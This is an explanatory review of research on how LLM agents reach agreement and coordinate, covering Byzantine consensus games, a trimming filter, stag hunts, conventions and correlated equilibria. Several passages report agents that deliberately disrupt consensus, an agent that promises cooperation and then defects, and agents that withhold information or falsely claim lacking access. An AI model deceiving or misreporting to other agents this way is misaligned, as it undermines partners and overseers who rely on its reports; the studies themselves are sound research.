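Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including sending contradictory messages to different agents. The name comes from a version of the generals' problem in which some of the generals are traitors. A classical theorem says that N agents, of which B are Byzantine, can be sure of reaching exact agreement if and only if

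N ≥ 3B + 1.

The theorem assumes that every agent can reach every other directly, that messages arrive on time, and that each agent knows who sent each message.

With three agents, an honest majority isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose a leader sends an order to two followers, who then tell each other what they heard. The first follower heard "attack", but the second reports having heard "retreat". If the second follower is lying, the first should obey the honest leader and attack. If the leader sent contradictory orders, the first follower has received the same messages, so it still attacks. The second follower heard "retreat" and retreats by the same reasoning, so the two honest followers act differently. With a third follower, the honest ones can take a majority of the orders the followers report hearing.

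Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one made agreement collapse, although groups with one, two or three were within the classical bound. Again, games usually stalled, and the groups rarely agreed on an invalid number.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the researchers made every Byzantine agent send the same message to everyone. The honest agents all saw the same list of numbers each round, so they could have agreed by all applying any fixed rule to it, such as taking the middle number. That number might have come from a Byzantine agent, which would have made the agreement invalid. The Byzantine agents could also vote against stopping, which made it harder for the others to finish.

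### A filter around the agents

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether an algorithm from the older theory could help. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, with 15 honest agents and a growing number of Byzantine ones. Their game was easier to finish than the previous one because it ran for a fixed number of rounds without a vote, and agreement on any number counted as success. They also prompted the honest agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

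The filter is ordinary code that runs between the incoming messages and the language model. In each round, it does the following for every honest agent:

1. It collects the proposals from the previous round and sorts them.
2. It removes the B lowest and the B highest.
3. It passes the rest to the model, which makes the agent's next proposal.

Suppose there are seven agents, two of them Byzantine, and the proposals are 1, 18, 20, 22, 24, 25 and 49. The filter removes the two lowest and the two highest, leaving 20, 22 and 24 for the model. A Byzantine proposal can survive only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. If one survives, the filter has removed B proposals below it and B above it, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. At most B − 1 on each side can come from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one on each side is honest.

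Without the filter, groups often failed to agree even when a suitable algorithm existed under the classical bound. With six Byzantine agents, they never agreed in tests of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. With the filter, they agreed almost every time.

The filter doesn't need an exact value of B. Anand and Pappas set it to remove six proposals from each end while they varied the true number of Byzantine agents, with ten runs for each case:

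| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row is the most relevant to agents that are merely uncoordinated, because the filter had no hostile agents to defend against. It still made agreement reliable where the agents had often failed to agree. The filter discarded all but the few proposals nearest the middle, which left the agents very little to disagree about. Much of its benefit may therefore come from giving the agents a common rule, which those in the previous experiment lacked.

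The results overstate how well the filter defends against Byzantine agents, because these agents didn't know about it and were told to push towards the extremes with the kind of proposals it removes. The filter worked even with more Byzantine agents than the theorem's guarantee covers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler opponent could propose numbers inside the honest range. In a second network, where agents heard only from their neighbours, agreement was already common without the filter, which added little. The filter also needs proposals that can be ranked from lowest to highest, so it can't be applied to conflicting reports of whether a bridge is open.

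### When the record of play is corrupted

In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a safe action, "hare", and a risky one, "stag", which gives the best result if enough players choose it. The two trucks with an open bridge are playing a two-player version. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran stag hunts with groups of up to five agents. In the main case, an agent that chooses stag gets 4 if at least three of the five choose it and 0 otherwise, and an agent that chooses hare always gets 2. The agents announce their choices in turn, and each sees the earlier announcements.

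A simulator reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose stag, later agents saw "hare" with a made-up justification, and the simulator calculated the payoffs as if the agent had chosen hare. None of the agents knew about the reversals. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, one of seven that included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much older Llama 3.1 8B.

Groups succeeded in 97.2 per cent of rounds when one agent in five was corrupted, but in only 12.3 per cent when four in five were. Most of this fall came from the simulator reversing the corrupted agents' choices, rather than from a collapse of trust. With four agents corrupted, the agents' original choices would still have succeeded in 77.8 per cent of rounds. If all five chose stag, the reversals left only one stag and the group failed. A group could succeed only if at least two of the four corrupted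 agents had originally chosen hare.

An honest agent's probability of choosing stag was about 50 percentage points higher when all the reports it could see said "stag" than when none did. A simple rule matched 83 to 85 per cent of honest agents' choices. The rule chooses stag when the share of visible reports saying "stag" is high enough to give stag the higher expected payoff. In the five-player game, that threshold is about 0.39. The rule matched only about 62 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's choices.

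The simulator carried out the reversed choices as well as displaying them, so the record correctly showed the choices that would count. An agent that saw four "hare" reports was right to choose hare. The results are therefore not evidence that false messages fooled the agents. To measure the effect of false information, researchers would have to corrupt the messages but not the actions, which Liu, Dalton and colleagues leave to future work. The five-player groups also had no matching test without corruption.

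### When an agent breaks its word

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) separates words from actions by having four agents each broadcast one word and then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Hare always pays 3, and stag pays 0 if anyone else chooses hare. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that all the others will. The first groups mixed Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Later groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

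When one agent always promised "stag" and then chose hare, the group could never succeed. In the first round, 98 per cent of the other agents' choices were stag. That fell to 43 per cent in the second round and was still 38 per cent in the fifth, although the liar had broken its word every time. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hare permanently and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing stag and averaged 0.45. All of them had the same evidence, so the failure was in how they used it. Qwen and Llama mentioned the betrayal in their written reasoning in only 16 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet.

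El Mir and colleagues also limited whose words each agent could see, this time with no liar. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw every word and the others saw only that agent's. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four hunted stag:

| Visible words | Prompt describes who sees what | Prompt doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
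| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Mostly the central agent's (star) | 0% | 80% |

In the ring, the same missing word either barely affected cooperation or ruined it, depending on the prompt. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about the limits worry about the players they can't hear. This would be a problem of common knowledge, because each agent would be sure of the game's payoffs but unsure what the others had seen or would do.

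But the prompt that didn't describe the limits also left out the number of players, so an agent that saw two words may have thought it had heard from everyone. The wording mattered even without limits. In the first row, all words were visible under both prompts, and cooperation still differed by 30 percentage points.

### Failures in working systems

These experiments create the conditions for a particular failure, so they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.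 *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports overall failure rates ranging from 41 to 87 per cent across the frameworks.

Those rates cover failures of every kind. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), using the same taxonomy, attributes 32.3 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents. That share includes drifting off the task (7.4 per cent), failing to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent), ignoring another agent's input (1.9 per cent) and withholding information (0.8 per cent).

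The last figure seems to conflict with HiddenBench, where most discussions failed because agents didn't share facts. But every HiddenBench task depends on private facts, and many ordinary tasks may not. Withholding is also hard to detect in a transcript, because the annotator has to know that an agent held a fact and that the fact mattered. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different failure, a forecasting case in which an agent shared a correct minority view and criticism from other agents suppressed it.

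Cemri and colleagues' systems are now at least a year and a half old, and each worked for a single user or owner. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which more recent agents acted for different people or organisations. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and tools and could reach the others only through messages.

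No agent in these runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying. Agents also failed to ask one another for information. One listed an expert report as "not provided" although it had never contacted the agent that had the file. Whether agents contacted one another depended mostly on whether the task description named the missing documents.

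The message system did not reconcile what two agents believed or recorded, so an agent could receive a correct fact and still file a record that contradicted it. Agents that succeeded had sometimes compared their records line by line before filing. Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claim about how often each failure occurs, and they can't fully separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it.

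### Telling the causes apart

Two agents can give different answers because they have different evidence, because one has made a mistake, or because they interpret the same evidence differently. Only the third is the kind of disagreement that differing priors produce. To detect it, an experimenter has to give every agent all the evidence and then ask each one separately what it concludes.

HiddenBench comes closest to this test. After full disclosure, nearly every GPT-4.1 agent chose the right answer, so there was almost no disagreement left to explain. Reasoning errors can be identified from Silo-Bench's logs, which show which agents had all the data and still got the answer wrong. Anand and Pappas can identify a fault in the protocol because their filter changed what the agents saw but not the model. It is harder to separate the causes using transcripts of ordinary work, like those Cemri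 and colleagues annotated. Shekkizhar and colleagues could check an agent's claims against a record of what its computer had done, but they note that an outside observer without that record couldn't tell whether a false "not provided" was a lie.

In HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and both number games, every agent in a group ran on the same model. Such agents probably start with similar priors, so these experiments were unlikely to produce a lasting disagreement about facts. El Mir and colleagues mixed models from different developers, and those agents responded to the same broken promises in opposite ways. But the promises were about what a player would do next, and the rules and payoffs were never in dispute.

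## Experiments in which agents must coordinate without messages

Agents that can't exchange messages must choose among equilibria by predicting one another. Even if both dispatch agents know that the bridge is open, they can't work out from the payoffs alone whether to expect north–north or south–south. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position often rely on details that have nothing to do with payoffs. He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Nobody gains more by meeting there than elsewhere, but each person can expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

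A convention solves the same problem through habit. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, a convention is roughly a regularity in behavior, such as driving on the left, that people follow because they expect others to, even though a different one would have worked as well.

An option helps two agents coordinate only if it stands out to both. Suppose two agents each independently pick one of four options, and let pₓ and qₓ be the probabilities with which they pick option x. They match with probability Σ pₓqₓ, which is 0.25 if they choose at random. If both have the same favourite and each picks it 90 per cent of the time, they match at least 81 per cent of the time. But if they have different favourites, and each picks its own 90 per cent of the time and the other three options equally often, they match only about 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

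### What the other agent has reason to notice

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether language models can find an option that stands out to their partner as well as to themselves. Each of two agents receives a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other:

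- In the symmetric condition, both know both professions. "Stitches" has a connection to each, so both should pick it.
- In the asymmetric condition, the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon. The surgeon doesn't know its partner's profession, but knows that the partner knows its own. The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so both should pick "scalpel".
- In the zero-knowledge condition, neither knows the other's profession, and both know this. They should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

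Fourteen models each played 90 games with a copy of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro and its partner both picked the expected word in nearly all symmetric and asymmetric games. It did poorly in the zero-knowledge condition unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew.

The other models were mostly small, and they did much worse. Most failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of the symmetric games. In the asymmetric condition, their success rates were around 20 to 30 per cent, usually because the better-informed agent didn't account for what its partner didn't know. In the zero-knowledge condition, most succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games when they were asked about the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Two agents choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time. The models' success rates are rough, because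 each model played only ten games for each combination of prompt and condition.

In one zero-knowledge trial, an agent in the tailor's role made a typical mistake. It chose "fabric" as the word most closely associated with tailoring, but tailoring was relevant only to its own role, which its partner didn't know. A surgeon that reasoned the same way would choose "scalpel", and their choices wouldn't match. In another trial, an agent in the tailor's role noticed that "stitches" pairs with both "fabric" and "scalpel", which leaves "bicycle" as the odd one out. Its partner could notice this too without knowing anyone's profession.

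Agents could coordinate without choosing the expected word. Two agents that always chose the alphabetically first word would win every game in all three conditions, but Rocca and colleagues would count their word as wrong in about two-thirds of those wins. The test therefore measures whether agents reason about each other's knowledge in a particular way, which isn't quite the same as whether they can coordinate.

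### Conventions that differ from one model to the next

An agent that plays only with copies of itself may succeed through habits that other agents don't share. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed this problem for designers who build their agents separately. "Zero-shot" means that the agents don't practice together before researchers test them. The designers can agree on a general rule for training, but they can't agree on how to play each game because they don't know which games their agents will play together.

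Hu and colleagues' rule, Other-Play, trains an agent to do well with a partner that may have swapped any labels that are interchangeable in the game. It looks for the joint strategy π = (π₁, π₂) that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the pair's payoff and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. For example, suppose two agents must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train with copies of themselves can settle on any of the nine better levers, but separately trained pairs would then match only about one time in nine. Other-Play selects the tenth lever, because it is the only one that no relabelling can change.

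In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with language models. They used several small games, including a narrow tunnel in which one of two agents has to let the other pass, and tested one called Cat & Dog most closely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can turn on a light that he can see or leave it off, with no effect on the score. She can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that he sees the animal. She can also end the game and take 1 point for the pair. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

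If Alice and Bob had agreed that "on" means "cat", they could get 10 every time, but "on" could equally well mean "dog". Let m be the probability that Bob interprets the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, signalling has an expected payoff of 10m − 10(1 − m), or 20m − 10. Removing the wall guarantees 5 if Bob guesses sensibly, so Alice should signal only if m is at least 0.75. Under Other-Play, the two meanings are interchangeable, so m is one half, the signal is uninformative, and Alice removes the wall.

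When language models from different developers played together, they averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that neither meaning was inherently better but chose "on" for the cat, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean "dog", reasoning that turning on a light is a warning. The two conventions were plausible but incompatible. Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently enough to coordinate with itself.

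Other models had trouble even with copies of themselves. Over 100 games, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and its pairs scored zero or less in 53 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9 per cent. As Alice, Grok consistently turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. One likely reason is that the model saw only one animal at a time. Turning on the light to mean "this one" can seem sensible for either animal unless the model considers what it would do if it saw the other.

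GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but once told, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal. It behaved as though the two copies shared a convention, even though it had no consistent one.

Neither capability nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues added a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time, so both were able to play safely.

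The researchers also had five models write programs that specified how both players would behave. A program's first player usually did better with its own second player than with another program's, even when the same model had written both programs. In Cat & Dog, some programs matched "on" with "cat" because they put cat before dog and on before off. Others matched "off" with "cat" because they treated off as 0 and on as 1. Alphabetical order could also cause mismatches across languages, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

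Labels can help when different models interpret them the same way. In a simple card game with two equally good conventions and a safe option worth 8, programs from different models nearly always matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, and came close to the maximum of 10. Other-Play can't use the order of letters and numbers, so it would take the safe 8. But labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In another game, the programs could choose a lever that paid slightly more than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

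### When identical agents need to act differently

Copies of one model may do well when they need to choose the same action, but are at a disadvantage when they need to choose different ones. Suppose two copies have the same information and each independently chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. They choose the same action with probability p² + (1 − p)² and different actions with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, they match 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. Whatever the value of p, they choose different actions at most half the time unless something distinguishes them.

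Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested copies of 13 models in single-round games without communication. Each agent knew that the other was running the same model. They scored each pair from −1 for the worst possible total payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the total at the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players get 3 and 2 if they both choose A, 2 and 3 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The equilibrium in which both players randomise gives each 1.2 on average, or 2.4 in total. A pair that always matches gets a total of 5 and scores 1, while a pair that matches half the time averages a total of 2.5 and scores (2.5 − 2.4)/(5 − 2.4), or about 0.04.

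Two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in stag hunts and in games where both players benefit if each contributes. But Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5 in games that required the players to choose different actions. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, and having fewer actions to choose from didn't reliably help.

The two leading commercial models in the test avoided this drop. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players had to differ, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. If differing pays 1 and matching pays nothing, two indistinguishable agents can't score above 0, so these models must have used some difference between the players. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but they also report querying the copies as Players 1 and 2. If the prompts revealed those roles, a rule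 such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would have been enough for them to choose differently.

Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the 11 open-weight models in teams, and these models did worse in larger groups. When two teams of two or three agents chose between three actions instead of two, nearly all scores fell below the Nash benchmark. Even the score of Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models with two actions, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the team game that rewarded similar choices.

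Identical agents can also act alike because they receive the same irrelevant information. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four copies of a model a task in which a third of the group should participate. The group's loss is (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participates. The loss is smallest, about 0.007, when exactly one agent participates. If each agent independently participates with probability 1/3, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or about 0.056.

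Each agent's prompt included an identifier, a long random number unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if the identifier fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When agents had different random identifiers, average losses were between 0.041 and 0.051, well below the 0.111 expected if no agent ever participated. When all four agents received the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91 per cent of Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini's, and average losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini.

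Giving agents different identifiers didn't help if the identifiers began with the same timestamp. These identifiers all had low values, so more than 90 per cent of the agents participated. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem, but with a shared identifier, every agent still made the same choice in 61 per cent of Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's. This behaviour would have been useful in a game that required matching choices, because the shared identifier would have worked as a public signal. This task needed something more like the private messages of the mediator in the first section, which can direct different agents to different actions.

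In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of agents that could adjust their proposals over several rounds. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded if the proposals added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's proposals or know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

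If ten agents must propose whole numbers that add up to 45, they can't all propose the same one, because the total would be a multiple of ten. They might all propose 5, be told the total is too high, all propose 4, be told it is too low, and keep alternating. To succeed, they have to propose different numbers, such as 4 from five agents and 5 from the rest. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents could often solve the task, but each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Making the model's output more random raised the odds, as one would expect if small differences help agents stop making the same adjustments.

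Riedl also gave agents different personas and, in some groups, told them to consider what the others might do. This made them take on more distinct roles but didn't significantly change the success rate. Groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting and undershooting the target. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that depended on everyone else, which Riedl calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Even so, Qwen3 groups succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 groups. Riedl describes Qwen3 as a reasoning model, but the version listed is instruction-tuned, so the result may not apply to models trained specifically to reason at length.

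### How a group settles on a convention

Agents that play together repeatedly can create a convention they didn't share at the start. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a ten-round version of Cat & Dog that replaced the animals and light with coloured levers and shapes. Revealing the answer every round would earn 50 points, but pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Once a signal had worked, both agents could use it again. The instruction that had made them play more safely in the single-round game lowered their scores to 50, because they kept revealing the answer instead of building a convention.

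In larger groups, agents can settle on a convention without seeing what the whole group is doing. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word and then see what the other picked. They earn points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Groups could agree on one word through these pairwise meetings alone. A group could also consistently favour one word even when its individual members had no initial preference.

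*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how the outcome depends on the number of agents. In each experiment, agents chose between two words, gaining 100 points when they matched the agent they met and losing 50 when they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, which gives 1,365 possible memory states, including those with fewer than five meetings. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. Groups run with actual model calls gave similar results. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all now well behind the leading systems.

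A simpler model helps to explain what they found. Suppose half of a group uses word A and half uses word B. When two agents with different words meet, the agent using B switches with probability 0.5 and the agent using A switches with probability 0.4. A gains a user if only the B agent switches, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It loses one if only the A agent switches, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For a group of N agents, the probability that everyone ends up using A is

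1 / (1 + (2/3)^(N/2)).

The probability that the group settles on A is 0.60 for two agents, 0.88 for ten and 0.99 for twenty-four. No agent preferred A at the start, but after a mismatch the agents gave it up slightly less readily than B. A few chance meetings can still lead a small group to settle on B, but in a large group chance averages out and this small difference decides the result. If only 30 per cent of agents started with A, the group would still settle on it about 72 per cent of the time with ten agents and almost always with a hundred.

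Flint and colleagues found similar effects with language models, whose responses depend on more of their history. In one case, GPT-4o had no clear initial preference between two words, but groups of three agents settled on one particular word 59.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 72.0 per cent with ten agents, 98.1 per cent with a hundred and practically 100 per cent with a thousand. In another case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

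For very large groups, the researchers described the process with an equation. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term counts the agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those entering it. Agreement on a word is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents switch away. Usually the group settled on the same word each time, either because only that word was stable or because both were stable but the group's starting point led to that one. In large Llama groups, neither word in one pair was stable, so the agents kept using both. Identical agents therefore don't always reach a convention, even if they interact indefinitely.

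Different models could also settle on opposite conventions, even when their individual agents had very similar initial preferences. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Flint and colleagues didn't mix the models. But if two companies each ran a large group of agents before connecting them, the groups could have conflicting conventions and fail to coordinate, and testing a single agent from each company wouldn't reveal the conflict.

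### Similar training and shared error

Two copies of one model are more likely to share a prior than two models from different developers, so Aumann's agreement theorem is more likely to apply to them. But the theorem doesn't require the common prior to be accurate. If a bridge is open but the same training leads both dispatch agents to give that a probability of 0.2, they agree with each other, go south every morning, and never learn that the bridge is open.

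Whether a shared error lasts depends on what the agents can learn from the results of their actions. In the earlier supplier example, agents that disagree about which supplier is better can get 0 forever. If both are 95 per cent sure that the worse supplier is better, they choose it together and get −1. That payoff is lower than 0, but it is possible only if the other supplier is better, so both can correct their belief after one round.

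Shared errors also make agreement less useful as evidence. If five agents each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is correct about 94 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is correct only 80 per cent of the time, even though it is always unanimous. When all four agents in one of Ezaki and colleagues' groups made the same choice, each had applied much the same rule to the same number, so they had not found four independent reasons for it.

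Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent choices. In a task where agents need to choose differently, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 per cent of the time on a set of identifiers that Ezaki and colleagues designed for testing. Independent choices would have matched about 53 per cent of the time. Yet in Cat & Dog, where agents need to match, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite meanings to the same light. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed models from different developers, so how much shared habits would affect such groups is unknown.

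## Arrangements that replace a referee

Agents can do much of a referee's work with shared signals, records, conversation, payments and threats. For example, they could use a timestamp that reaches all of them to work out whose turn it is, although the same timestamp can ruin a task in which they should act differently. Each of these substitutes requires the agents to have something in common already, such as a prior, a set of payoffs or a log of past events.

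### A signal in Chicken

If we delete the middle row and centre column from Aumann's three-by-three game in the first section, we are left with a game of Chicken:

| | Second agent gives way | Second agent goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First agent gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First agent goes ahead | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which one agent goes ahead and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each agent gives way with probability 2/3. Each then gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and the two crash one time in nine.

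Now suppose that a device draws one of four equally likely cards and privately shows each agent its own half. Two of the cards tell both agents to give way. The third tells only the first agent to go ahead, and the fourth tells only the second. If the other agent follows its instruction, following is also best for this one:

- An agent that reads "go ahead" knows that the other has read "give way". Going ahead pays 7 and giving way pays 6.
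- An agent that reads "give way" could be looking at any of three cards, and the other agent gives way on two of them. Giving way is worth (6 + 6 + 2)/3 = 14/3. Going ahead is worth (7 + 7 + 0)/3, which is also 14/3, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying.

The agents average 5.25 each and never crash. If a larger share of the cards told both to give way, an agent could gain by disobeying. With three such cards in five, an agent that read "give way" would expect 5 from obeying and 5.25 from going ahead.

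The four-card deck leaves no margin for error about the payoffs. An agent that believes the payoff from a crash is 1 instead of 0 would expect 5 from going ahead after reading "give way", so it would disobey. The designer could prevent this by removing one of the two cards that tell both agents to give way, which leaves the mediator's scheme from the first section. The average payoff would fall by a quarter of a point to 5, but an agent with this mistaken belief would no longer gain by disobeying, so the scheme would work even for agents with slightly different models of the game.

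Agents without such a device can coordinate using anything they both see. If the first agent goes ahead on odd dates and the second on even dates, they never crash and average 4.5 each. But both agents can give way at once only if the messages are private.

The agents also have to agree on how the signals work. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) ensures this by assuming a common prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a version in which rational agents follow a correlated equilibrium with or without a common prior, but only a common prior makes it "objective", meaning that everyone uses the same probabilities. Without one, each agent might think that whenever it reads "go ahead", the other gives way nine times in ten. Each would then expect a payoff of 6.3 from going ahead and 5.6 from giving way,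 so if both read "go ahead", both would follow the instruction and crash.

Signals also can't make an agent act against its own interest. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as Chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The models chose the socially beneficial action in 62 per cent of cases, and game-theoretic interventions improved results by up to 18 per cent. Among agents that maximise their own payoffs, a good signal could produce such an improvement in Chicken or a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better for each agent whatever the signal.

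### Regret matching

Agents that play repeatedly can use their history as the signal. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a learning rule called regret matching. After t rounds, an agent that has just played action j does the following:

1. It finds every past round in which it played j.
2. For each alternative k, it works out how much more it would have earned by playing k in those rounds, if the others had acted as they did. It divides the total by t. If the result is positive, this is its regret for not having played k.
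3. It switches to k with a probability equal to that regret divided by μ, a fixed number large enough that the agent always has some chance of staying with j. Otherwise it plays j again.

Suppose an agent has played ten rounds of Chicken and went ahead in six of them, including the last. The other agent gave way in two of those six rounds and went ahead in four, so this agent earned 14 from them. Giving way in all six would have earned 2 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 20. Its regret is the difference divided by the ten rounds played, 6/10 = 0.6, and if μ is 15, it gives way in the next round with probability 0.6/15 = 0.04.

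Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every agent follows this rule, then with probability one the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. The definition of regret shows why small regrets have this effect. Let z(a) be the share of past rounds in which the agents played the combination a. The average gain from replacing j with k is then

D(j, k) = Σ z(j, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)].

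If we replace z with a mediator's distribution, this is what an agent would gain by playing k whenever the mediator recommended j. In a correlated equilibrium, that gain is never positive. So when all regrets fall to zero, the record of play has the same distribution as the recommendations of a mediator whom everyone would obey. In Chicken, for example, if the record matches the four-card deck, an agent's regret for giving way is ½ × (7 − 6) + ¼ × (0 − 2) = 0.

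Agents using regret matching must know their own payoffs and see what everyone did, but they don't need a prior, a forecast or any knowledge of the others' payoffs, so two agents with very different priors could both use it. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version for agents that see only their own past actions and payoffs. It uses the rounds in which an agent played an alternative to estimate what that alternative would have earned in other rounds. A truck that never goes north has no such rounds, so it can't learn about an untested bridge from this version either.

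Because agents following the rule switch only some of the time, the two trucks don't keep swapping roads every morning. Suppose both agents know that the bridge is open, and on the first morning the first truck goes north while the second goes south. The first agent's regret is 8 and the second's is 2. If both always switched when they had any regret, they would swap roads forever. With μ at 16, the first switches with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/8, so the probability that they swap is only 1/16. The probability that only the first switches, putting both trucks on the south road, is 7/16, and the probability that only the second switches, putting both on the north road, is 1/16. Once both have gone south, neither agent has any regret, so they stay there.

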